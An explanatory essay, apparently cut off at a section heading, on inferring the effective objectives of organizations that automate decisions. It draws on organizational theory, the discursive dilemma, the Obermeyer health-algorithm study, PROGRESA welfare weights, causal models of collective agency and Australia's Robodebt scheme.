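# Locating the goals of organizations that delegate decisions to AI systems

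## What it means for an organization to have a goal

An organizational goal is an outcome that guides an organization's decisions and serves as a standard for its work. *Organizational Goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018), a review of the research, distinguishes goals from measurable targets, so better public health would be a goal and a count of vaccinations a target. Scholars have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether an organization can have a goal or only the people inside it can. This disagreement has gained practical importance with automated decision-making, which is the use of a rule or model to make a decision or determine its main content, whether or not a person signs it. Software that decides who gets a benefit or a job must compute something specific, which may differ from the goal the organization's leaders announce.

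A hypothetical office pays sickness benefit, and in its mission statement it promises to pay everyone who qualifies. A contractor has supplied a formula that scores each claim by estimating the chance that the office will later have to recover an overpayment. Any score above 60 brings up a draft refusal on the caseworker's screen. The regional manager expects each caseworker to close 25 claims a day, which leaves about 19 minutes per claim. A woman with irregular earnings applies. She qualifies, but her claim scores 71 because irregular earnings were associated with overpayments in past claims. A 40-minute call to her employer would settle the matter, but the caseworker sends the refusal instead.

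Changing one thing at a time shows what affects the decision. If the office rewords its mission statement, the same letter goes out. If it cuts the quota to 12, the caseworker has time for the call. If the formula instead estimates whether the claimant qualifies, the draft refusal probably never appears. The mission statement gives the office's stated purpose, which is what an organization's law, charter or leadership says its decisions are for. An organization's effective objective is what its decisions in fact favour, as shown by which changes in circumstances or instructions would alter them. For this office, it is something like "avoid overpayments, at 19 minutes a claim". Nobody in the office has to want this. The caseworker may be sorry for the woman, the manager may never have thought about refusals, and the contractor built what the contract asked for. An outsider who wants to know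 the effective objective has to test the decisions by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed.

### Constraints, bargains and operating policies

Herbert Simon, an American scholar of decision-making, took up this gap between personal aims and organizational results in 1964. He thought that theorists needed the idea of an organizational goal, but that it tempted them to treat the organization as a single actor. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* (Linder and Foss, 2018) summarizes his solution, which was to break the goal up into the constraints that a role places on whoever fills it. These constraints are only indirectly connected to the person's motives for taking the job. For example, the caseworker works for a salary, and the 25 claims are a requirement of the role.

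The diet problem in Simon's later paper, *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, helps illustrate the idea. The problem is to find the cheapest combination of foods that stays within certain nutritional limits. Low cost would naturally be called the goal here, and the nutritional limits constraints. A cook could equally fix the budget and look for the most protein, which would make protein the goal and cost a constraint. A cook who wanted any diet under the budget and above every minimum would have only a list of conditions to meet, with no goal among them. In each case, the conditions that bind determine the menu. If the cheapest diet already contains more iron than required, the iron minimum doesn't bind, and raising it slightly doesn't change the diet. In the benefits office, the quota is a binding condition, unlike the mission statement.

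*Bureaucracy in Quest for Feasibility* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2012) describes an organization whose head faces an optimization problem under constraints, while the bureaucracy below faces only the constraints and must make many small decisions without violating any of them. Even satisfying the constraints is computationally hard, which in their account is why bureaucracies so often rely on past cases. In this model, most of the people who make an organization's decisions do so without reference to its goal.

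Simon's account does not explain where the constraints come from. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that they come from bargaining. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote, in a line that Gibbons (2019) quotes in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*. A firm is a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others who want different things and continue to want different things after joining. The executive is a kind of political broker who holds the coalition together with side payments, many of which are policy commitments rather than money. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. That promise also fixes what the school will pursue from then on.

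Kotlar and colleagues describe such bargaining as giving a firm several goals at once, for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Managers look for good enough results on each goal and attend to the goals in turn, so they can put off deciding which matters most. The benefits office's quota may have come from a similar bargain. Perhaps the finance department agreed to more staff on condition that each of them closed 25 claims. If so, anyone who wants to cut the quota has to reopen that deal, however obvious the harm. Bargaining also affects what people report. Cyert and March expected members to slant information to influence decisions, and recipients to discount it accordingly.

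The sociologist Charles Perrow complained in 1961 that students of organizations had looked closely at morale, turnover and supervision but comparatively little at goals. He distinguished official goals, the general purposes stated in charters and annual reports, from operative goals, the ends an organization pursues through its actual operating policies. Kerr (1975), in an article on reward systems, borrows Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". Kerr's example is "All Americans are entitled to health care", to which hardly anyone objects. Such vagueness lets people who would quarrel over priorities sign the same document. An operative goal loses supporters because it has to specify where the money will come from and which other goals will go without.

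An organization's stated purpose is close to what Perrow calls its official goal. Its effective objective is a little wider than his operative goal, because it includes results that no policy was meant to produce. For example, someone in the benefits office chose to avoid overpayments, but the office's decisions also tend towards refusing people with irregular earnings, which nobody chose.

### Whether a group can hold a view of its own

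The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that groups, as well as individuals, can have goals. They use "group agent" to mean an organized collective that has goals and beliefs of its own, over and above those of its members, and acts on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an agent of any kind must have states that represent how things are, have states that represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The conditions are easy to meet, and List (2019) allows in *Group Responsibility* that one can read even a thermostat as meeting them.

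List's case for counting firms and states as agents rests on explanation. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If they cannot make sense of what these bodies do in any other way, List argues, they have a provisional reason to believe that the agency is real, much as physicists believe in gravity because they cannot explain certain phenomena without it. The argument does not extend to the pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, whose behaviour an observer can explain person by person. Members of a group agent may disagree deeply, even about what the group is for. (List applies the same conditions to AI systems in order to ask whether they could bear responsibility.)

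Much of the support for the view comes from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three members of an appeals panel in the benefits office must decide whether to pay a claimant. The law requires payment if the claimant has both a lasting illness and an income below the limit, and forbids it otherwise. Each member reasons correctly from their own beliefs.

| Panel member | Lasting illness? | Income below limit? | Pay? |
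|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

A majority holds that the illness is lasting and a majority holds that the income is low enough, but a majority also holds that the panel should not pay. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes the same problem with three judges and a breach of contract. The panel has to choose between two procedures, which Pettit describes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. The members can debate the conditions and then vote on the conclusion, in which case the claimant gets nothing. Or they can vote on the conditions and let the conclusion follow, in which case the claimant gets the benefit even though two of the three would have refused it.

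Neither procedure is always the more generous one. In a case from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the trial court used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the judges vote on the conclusion, the appellant gets a retrial by two to one. If they vote on each ground separately, both are rejected two to one and there is no retrial.

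List and Pettit also proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting, and the proof for three people is short. Suppose the panel treats its members alike and decides every statement by the same rule, based only on how many members accept it. Negations such as "the illness is not lasting" also count as statements. In the votes above, two members accept "the illness is lasting" and one accepts its negation, and the panel must accept exactly one of the two. The rule must therefore either accept statements with two votes and reject those with one, or do the reverse. The first rule makes the panel affirm both conditions but refuse to pay, and the second makes it deny both but pay, so either one contradicts the law. To be sure of avoiding this, a group must relax at least one of these requirements. It might let the votes on the conditions determine the conclusion, or let one member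 decide. Its view on whether to pay then no longer depends only on how many members think it should.

Individualists doubt that groups literally have beliefs or goals. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, called talk of group beliefs and attitudes "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of describing the members. Linder and Foss record the same objection in management research, that a collective goal is at best "shorthand" for many people pursuing their own goals and affecting one another. List concedes that Quinton may be right about his own example, the industrial working class, which is too amorphous to be an agent, but does not extend the concession to firms or courts.

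A harder objection for List is that members who know the procedure can vote strategically. Member B thinks the income is too high and wants the panel to refuse the claim. When the panel votes on each condition, B will lose unless B also votes "no" on the illness, despite believing the claimant is ill. That condition then fails by two to one, and so does the claim. The record now shows a panel that did not believe in the illness, though two of its three members did. Explaining the decision by the panel's beliefs would be wrong, because B's strategic vote decided it.

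This seems to me-free individualism's best case, and it does tell against reading a group's beliefs straight off its record.

This is individualism's best case, but the point about procedure still holds. B has a reason to misreport only because the panel votes on the conditions. If the panel voted on the conclusion instead, honest voters would reach a different outcome even though no one's views had changed. People who believe in group agents and followers of Cyert and March can both accept this, and they can ask what an organization's decisions favour without first agreeing on whether it has a mind.

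### What changes when software decides

Twenty caseworkers can apply a vague goal for years without anyone defining it. One gives old people the benefit of the doubt, another is strict about paperwork, and the office's goal is implicit in their combined habits. With a formula, someone has to choose a target variable, the quantity that a model is trained to predict or a rule is built to compute. This variable is often a stand-in for what people really want. Jemielniak's *The Optimization Trap* describes how an aim such as better patient health becomes a set of measurable indicators, which become a computable target, which the algorithm then optimizes as though it were the aim.

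The person who makes that choice often works outside the hierarchy, for a software supplier or a consultancy. Drawing on a review by Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, Jemielniak argues that authority becomes concentrated in the design of the system, including its variables, training data and objective function, while responsibility is spread across the organization. Managers in Cyert and March's coalition can avoid ranking conflicting goals by attending to them in turn, but a formula that trades one goal against another needs weights. Whoever sets those weights resolves the coalition's conflict, perhaps without knowing about it.

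Two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw disagreed in 2026 about whether this makes organizations worse at deciding. Jemielniak holds that AI often makes decisions less rational even as it makes predictions more accurate. In this account, staff defer to the software's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Details that make a case unusual get lost, as when an American welfare system required a fixed address from a homeless applicant. Most importantly, precise answers lead people to stop asking whether the target is the right one.

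Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak is comparing software with an idealized human organization. Real organizations have long corrected their errors within existing norms without changing those norms, a pattern that Argyris and Schön documented in 1978. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster showed how an institution's routines can keep its own people from recognizing danger. Przegalinska and Jemielniak also read Simon differently. Jemielniak takes Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning to show that good judgment is more than optimization. Przegalinska points out that Simon spent decades on AI research and meant his theory to cover both minds and machines.

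Jemielniak and Przegalinska disagree most clearly about a health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It was supposed to find the patients who most needed extra care, and its target variable was the cost of their care. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Jemielniak sees a structural fault, since the algorithm worked as designed and its efficiency hid the disparity. Przegalinska sees a reason to choose a better proxy and audit for bias.

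Przegalinska is right about the baseline. Jemielniak relies heavily on failures, which alone cannot show that the same organizations made better decisions before they used the software. Przegalinska also notes that people can examine and contest a formal rule in ways that are difficult with private discretion, and the health-care study is an example. But adopting a better proxy requires someone who notices that the current one is wrong and someone with the power to replace it, and these may be different people who never speak to each other.

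Five questions help to find them, in a welfare agency or a ride-hailing platform as much as in the invented office.

1. What was the declared purpose? For the office, it was to pay everyone who qualifies.
2. Which item would have changed the decisions, had someone changed it? The quota would, and so would the formula's target variable. Elsewhere it may be a contract, a prompt or the values that training has given a model.
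3. Who saw the problem? The caseworker may have suspected it, and the woman certainly knew that she qualified.
4. Who had authority to change that item? The caseworker may be free to disregard one score and still have no say over the formula. The contractor can rewrite the formula but may need the office's permission, and the official who could give it may never have seen how the score works.
5. What did change it? If the woman wins an appeal, the panel has corrected a decision, and the next claimant with irregular earnings still scores 71. Correcting the objective means changing the rule, label, target, contract or instruction that produces all the outcomes.

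## Finding an organization's goal from its decisions

Anyone who distrusts an organization's mission statement has to infer its goal from its decisions. The best-known advice on how to do this is Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer was a British management consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to companies and governments.

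### Beer's maxim and its critics

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer wrote that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions" (quoted in Quality Digest). One example in the book is a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that Beer's car developed new faults before the garage could fix the old one. The company may have wanted to keep little money tied up in parts, but to Beer it ran a system for not supplying them. He held that purposes come from observers, so he treated neither description as the true one. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he recalled that the biggest confusion of his professional life was over the purpose of a health system, a question with "as many answers as interests involved".

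In a later address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), Beer called the maxim "bald fact" and recommended it as a better starting point than the usual attributions of good intention. Engineers still use it this way when they check whether a program records each message instead of assuming it works as intended. In political argument, people more often use it to accuse those in charge of wanting any harm that persists.

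Scott Alexander objected to this maxim in April 2025 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arguing that failures and side effects are both extremely common and that neither is a purpose. If the maxim were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that of New York's buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. But the hospital's staff are trying to cure everyone and often fail because cancer is hard to treat, and the emissions are a side effect of moving people around the city.

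Many readers defended the maxim (abbreviated POSIWID), and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* collects their arguments with Alexander's answers. The most popular defence was that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but says that the problem may just be hard or that several groups may have conflicting aims. In San Francisco, as he understands it, some groups build shelters for homeless people while others fight to stop the police from forcing anyone into one. Both do what they set out to do, and homelessness persists even though nobody is aiming for that.

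Another reader pointed out that Beer spent his career as a consultant to clients who defended failed systems by restating what the systems were for. On this reading, managers who know the results and carry on have accepted them. Alexander doubted that people argue like those clients. Defenders of a failing programme usually say that it needs more money, or that the proposed reform would make things worse.

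Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed one of the two tests that came out of the exchange. Borrowing from Catholic moral theology, she asked whether a system would happily give up the bad effect if it could keep the good one. The cancer hospital obviously would. Alexander liked the test but worried about a charity whose chief executive draws a high salary. If the charity could do the same good works without the salary, the board and donors would accept and the chief executive would refuse, so it is unclear what "the charity" would do.

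Alexander judged a proposed goal by whether it predicts the organization's decisions. The hospital will eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to raise its cure rate if someone offers one. If someone offers a way to bring a rising cure rate back down to 66%, the managers will think that person is insane. We would predict both responses if the hospital's goal is to cure as many patients as possible, and neither if its goal is to cure two-thirds of them.

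Alexander is right about Beer's slogan, but this test is closer to Beer's approach than it looks. It still relies on the hospital's conduct rather than its brochure, but it also considers what the hospital would do if someone offered it something different. Side effects and failures therefore don't count as goals, because an organization doesn't work to preserve them.

### Comparing people with the same score

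An investigator can sometimes apply such a test without changing anything, by finding people an organization treats alike and checking whether they are alike in the way that is supposed to matter. Obermeyer and colleagues did this in 2019 with the health-risk score that Jemielniak and Przegalinska later disagreed about.

A large American teaching hospital ran a programme of extra care for patients with complex needs. It chose patients using a commercial algorithm, which computed a score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' medical records, so they could measure illness without relying on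 the score.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of about 26%. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap came from the algorithm's target variable, which was cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was predicting cost well. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had poorer access to care. Without the cost data, the gap in illness might have meant that the algorithm was inaccurate. Since costs were about equal at the same score, the hospital, whatever it believed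 it was doing, was selecting patients by expected cost.

To confirm this, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The inputs and the patients stayed the same, so changing the label would have changed the decisions.

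The developer controlled the label. The paper does not name the company, but press reports identified it as Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tested a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper does not report that any hospital switched to the revised score.

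The figures describe a product of the mid-2010s. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2021, Obermeyer and others published a playbook advising health organizations to write down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then compare groups at equal scores.

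In 2024 the US health department issued a rule against discrimination through software that supports decisions about patients. It required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs. A hospital that looked only for those inputs would have missed the 2019 score, which did not use race, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

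Comparing people at equal scores works only if the investigator can measure what the organization claims to care about. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic conditions, which measures illness reasonably well but not quite who should get extra care. A nurse's phone calls may help a less sick patient much more than a very sick one.

### Inferring weights from who receives help

Suppose a programme puts one household ahead of another. Its designers may expect that household to gain more, or they may care about it more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a way to tell these apart. They estimate how much each household would gain, and then ask what relative importance the designers would have had to give each household for the actual ranking to make sense. In their model, the value of helping household *i* is

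$$\Delta S_i = \mu_i \left( \Delta v_{i0} + \sum_{j>0} \lambda_j \, \Delta v_{ij} + C \right)$$

Here $\Delta v_{i0}$ is the household's gain in a main outcome, such as consumption, and each $\Delta v_{ij}$ is its gain in some other outcome, such as health. The number $\lambda_j$ converts a gain in outcome *j* into units of the main one. $C$ is the value the policy places on giving help even when nothing measurable improves. The welfare weight $\mu_i$ depends on the household's characteristics and multiplies everything else. The model assumes that the programme ranks households by $\Delta S_i$, with some random error.

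In an example with two people, there is one outcome, and both $C$ and the error are zero. A would gain 10 units from the programme and B would gain 4, but the programme picks B. That makes sense only if $4\mu_B \geq 10\mu_A$, so B's weight is at least 2.5 times A's. This bound depends heavily on the assumption about $C$. If simply being in the programme were worth 10 units to anyone, the comparison would be 14 against 20, and B's weight would need to be only about 1.43 times A's. A single choice gives only a lower bound, but thousands of ranked households can narrow the estimate.

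Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about 197 pesos a month (roughly $20 at the time) if they kept up medical visits or school attendance. The government randomly chose which villages joined first, with 320 joining in 1998 and another 186 in 2000, so the researchers could compare similar households with and without the money. They used machine learning to estimate how the programme's effects varied across 6,642 households with children.

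Judged by its ranking alone, the programme favoured indigenous households, which ranked 47% higher than comparable households. But indigenous households also gained much more in consumption. After accounting for this, the ranking was consistent with a welfare weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households (roughly 4% to 19% lower, given the standard error). If the programme had weighted all households equally, it would have ranked indigenous households more than 300% higher, instead of 47%.

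Probably no one in the Mexican government decided to give indigenous families less weight. Officials first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then approximated that classification with a score based on characteristics such as housing and occupation, and finally took the list to community meetings for review. None of these steps involved estimating who would gain most. The lower weight probably came from ranking people by poverty when some equally poor people stood to gain more than others. In 2003 the government introduced a new score meant to give older and smaller households higher priority, and the weight it implied for indigenous households was about the same as for everyone else.

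The method depends on which outcomes and characteristics the investigator chooses to include. The model assigns no value to any outcome left out. The outcomes included for PROGRESA were consumption, children's sick days and missed school. Leaving out a characteristic can also mislead the investigator. For example, if officials favour one race and the model includes only income, their bias will look like a preference for people at a certain income.

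The investigator also needs experimental data on every kind of person, including people the policy excludes. PROGRESA's administrators produced such data when they chose at random which villages would join first. To get similar data, the invented benefits office would have to pay randomly chosen claimants, including some it would normally refuse.

Inferring goals from decisions also requires a lot of data, and even 6,642 households were too few for some purposes. The best estimate of the value the programme placed on preventing a child's sick day was negative, which is surely due to noise.

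Even with good data, the weights that would explain the ranking may not be anyone's actual preferences, because designers can be wrong about who will gain. Björkegren and colleagues think the method is useful for revealing such mismatches, since officials who dislike the weights their policy implies can change the policy.

### Changing something and watching what adapts

The most direct way to find an organization's goal is to intervene, changing its circumstances and observing how its decisions respond. This relies on the idea that something with a goal will act differently when its actions have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues (2023) worked out assumptions under which an investigator can use such responses to identify the agents in a system and their goals.

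Suppose the benefits office's candidate goal is avoiding overpayments. The ministry then agrees to write off all overpayments to people with irregular earnings, so refusing these people no longer saves the office anything. If the refusals stop, the office was refusing them to avoid overpayments. If the refusals continue, they may come from habit or from a formula that nobody has retrained. The result also depends on where the investigator draws the office's boundary and how long they wait, because the formula alone will never adapt, but an office that includes a contractor who retrains it every January might.

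Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this into a definition. A decision-maker counts as an agent with utility function $U$ if, however the investigator sets everything else in the system, it follows a policy that makes the expected value of $U$ as high as possible:

$$\text{policy} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \pi, \text{everything else}\,]$$

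In this framework, an agent is non-trivial if its behaviour also differs between at least two of those settings, which rules out things that never respond to anything. Other standards of rationality can replace this one.

Under this definition, the parts of a decision-maker can have different goals. Actor-critic learning, a common way to train software by trial and error, uses an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action, which changes the state of the world and leads to a reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. Training pushes the actor towards actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, and it pushes the critic towards accurate predictions. Neither part pursues the reward itself. If the critic overrated every action, the actor's predicted reward would rise without any increase in the actual reward. The critic, meanwhile, can be perfectly accurate even when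 the reward is low.

Together, though, the actor and critic do pursue the reward. Suppose going left gives a reward of 3 and going right gives 5. A well-trained critic predicts 3 and 5, so the actor goes right. If the reward for going left rises to 8, the critic's predictions become 8 and 5, and the actor switches to the left. With the critic frozen at its old predictions, the actor would have kept going right.

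Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could redraw the actor and critic as a single agent, but they did not argue for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the redrawing is legitimate. They accept a simple model as a summary of a detailed one if every permitted change to the detailed model's parts leads to the same outcomes as the corresponding change in the simple model. A model with one agent, whose utility is the reward, meets that condition. This explains how the system as a whole can seem to have an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though a standard test designed for diagrams with one agent implies that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

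The work was divided in a loosely similar way with the health-risk score. The developer tried to predict costs accurately, and the hospital enrolled patients with high scores. Together they selected expensive patients, which the hospital had not intended. Interviewing people at the developer and the hospital about their aims would not have revealed this.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a collective cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts ever changes how it acts in response to changes elsewhere. An office that ran entirely on fixed rules could refuse the same kinds of people for years without being an agent in this sense. It would still have an effective objective, because changing the rules would change the refusals.

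A group can be a collective agent to a greater or lesser degree, and the same paper measures this in a simulation of voting. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each vote on how much to pollute. Every citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the resulting votes. Then they tried to predict those results with a simpler model that treats each country as one agent with its own preferences. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

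The study compared three procedures. In median voting, the middle preference wins. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others, which gives them a reason to vote honestly. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the whole country.

| Voting procedure | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
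| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under either of the first two procedures, someone who knew nothing about individual citizens could predict each country's response quite well by treating the country as having a goal. With a random dictator, they would predict better by assuming that nothing had changed. Some of that failure comes from the randomness of the lottery, since the baseline's error is also nearly four times as large as in the other rows. The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but it offers something to measure in List and Pettit's debate about group agents, because whether it makes sense to say that a country wants less pollution can depend on how its citizens vote.

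Real organizations, such as welfare agencies, are harder to experiment on than teams of language models, which researchers can rerun with one instruction changed. An investigator can't rerun a real organization and usually has to wait for someone else to change a quota or a contract, and other things tend to change at the same time.

### Many goals fit the same decisions

Different objectives can produce the same behaviour, a problem that affects all of these methods and that even a perfect experiment leaves unsolved. In the extreme case, suppose someone claims that the benefits office values every possible outcome at exactly 7. Then whatever the office does achieves the highest value available. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a constant utility of this kind fits any behaviour. It makes no false predictions because it rules nothing out. Their requirement that an agent be non-trivial doesn't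 exclude it, since a constant utility also fits behaviour that changes from one setting to the next. They relate the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Researchers in that field have known since at least 2000 that behaviour does not generally determine the reward.

Goals more plausible than the constant utility can also be hard to tell apart. When the benefits office refused the woman with irregular earnings, it might have been avoiding overpayments, people with irregular earnings, or claims that take longer than 19 minutes. Any of these goals would have led to the same refusal. To separate them, an investigator needs a case where they would lead to different decisions, such as a claimant with irregular earnings whose employer has already sent a full statement. That claim is quick to check and carries little risk of overpayment,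 so only the goal of avoiding people with irregular earnings would lead to a refusal.

There are always more possible goals than test cases to distinguish them, so each method also relies on an assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues assumed that chronic conditions measure need. If the hospital had replied that it wanted to find patients whose costs it could reduce, the gap in illness would not have refuted that claim. Björkegren and colleagues show that a ranking that favours the poor could reflect a higher weight on the poor, equal weights or even a higher weight on the rich, depending on how much more the poor gain. The gains can be used to identify the weights only once the investigator has decided which gains to count. Jørgensen and colleagues have to assume a standard of rationality, and they describe a group that qualifies as a collective agent by one standard but not by another.

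An investigator can still reject a particular claim about an organization's goal. If the hospital had been choosing the sickest patients, Black and white patients with the same score would have been about equally sick, and they weren't. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this, and found the label that needed changing, without proving that the hospital had one true objective.

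## Robodebt: a savings target and an averaging rule

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to try to recover welfare overpayments it believed it had made. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a judgment on their compensation. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme, heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 government documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of her findings. With Robodebt, an outsider can also read what officials wrote while they were choosing the rule, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues had to infer the hospital's objective from patient data.

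### How the scheme produced a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year.

Human Services had compared these records for years. When they disagreed, a compliance officer looked at the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay details. Officers did this for about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. Under Robodebt, most cases were supposed to go through without an officer:

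1. The system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, Human Services sent a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient didn't answer, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given. This was often the full tax year of 26 fortnights.
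4. Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the system recorded an overpayment. Human Services then demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty.
5. It collected the debt from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or sent in debt collectors.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, and the system calculates

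$$\frac{13 \times 2{,}000 + 13 \times 0}{26} = 1{,}000.$$

It now treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would get A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The total is A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

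Averaging would not have harmed her if she had earned the same amount all year, or if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, which would have let the system spread the A$26,000 over the right 13 fortnights. But employers didn't have to give a period more precise than the tax year. An expert's report to the royal commission, described on Austaxpolicy, identifies students as a group that averaging was likely to misrepresent, because Australia's tax year and academic year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts work in January earns all their wages for that tax year in its second half.

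Answering the letter could make things worse. The woman would see her employer's name and the correct sum, A$26,000, and might well confirm it. Human Services did not warn people that it would then average the figure and bill them.

To disprove the debt, she would need payslips from perhaps five years earlier, although the department had advised people on its website to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Officials had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Many former recipients never got a letter because they had moved.

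Human Services could have expected this, because about 60% of the 2,600 people in its 2015 pilots did not respond. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts using averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to its own figures.

### From the savings target to the rule

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, where staff were under pressure to review more cases. The government had made debt reduction a priority, and ministers saw welfare as a good place to find savings. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and later prime minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

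In May 2015 the government put the scheme into its budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, more than fourteen times the number of files officers had reviewed for those years, which was about 20,000 a year. Contacting the employers in every case would have taken a great many officers. Averaging let Human Services raise a debt without contacting the employer, and requiring recipients to disprove the debt meant that the department did not have to investigate.

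The estimate was doubtful because a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment, as the woman's case shows, and because officers had probably already found most of the large overpayments from those years.

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Human Services also had reason to doubt averaging. That year it compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

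LSJ, a legal magazine, notes that the royal commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the legal advice on to Human Services on receiving it. But in January 2015, while the two departments were preparing a brief for Morrison, Social Services sent Human Services its objections. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible at Human Services, responded by removing every mention of averaging and of the need for new legislation from the draft.

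Social Services got part of this back. The version Morrison signed on 20 February said the law would have to change, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Eleven days later, officials had a proposal ready for Cabinet that said no legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March.

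Legalizing the scheme would have meant asking Parliament to retroactively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before. Holmes thought this would certainly have met opposition. The officials changed the wording of the proposal but not the rule.

### What staff, tribunals and the Ombudsman did

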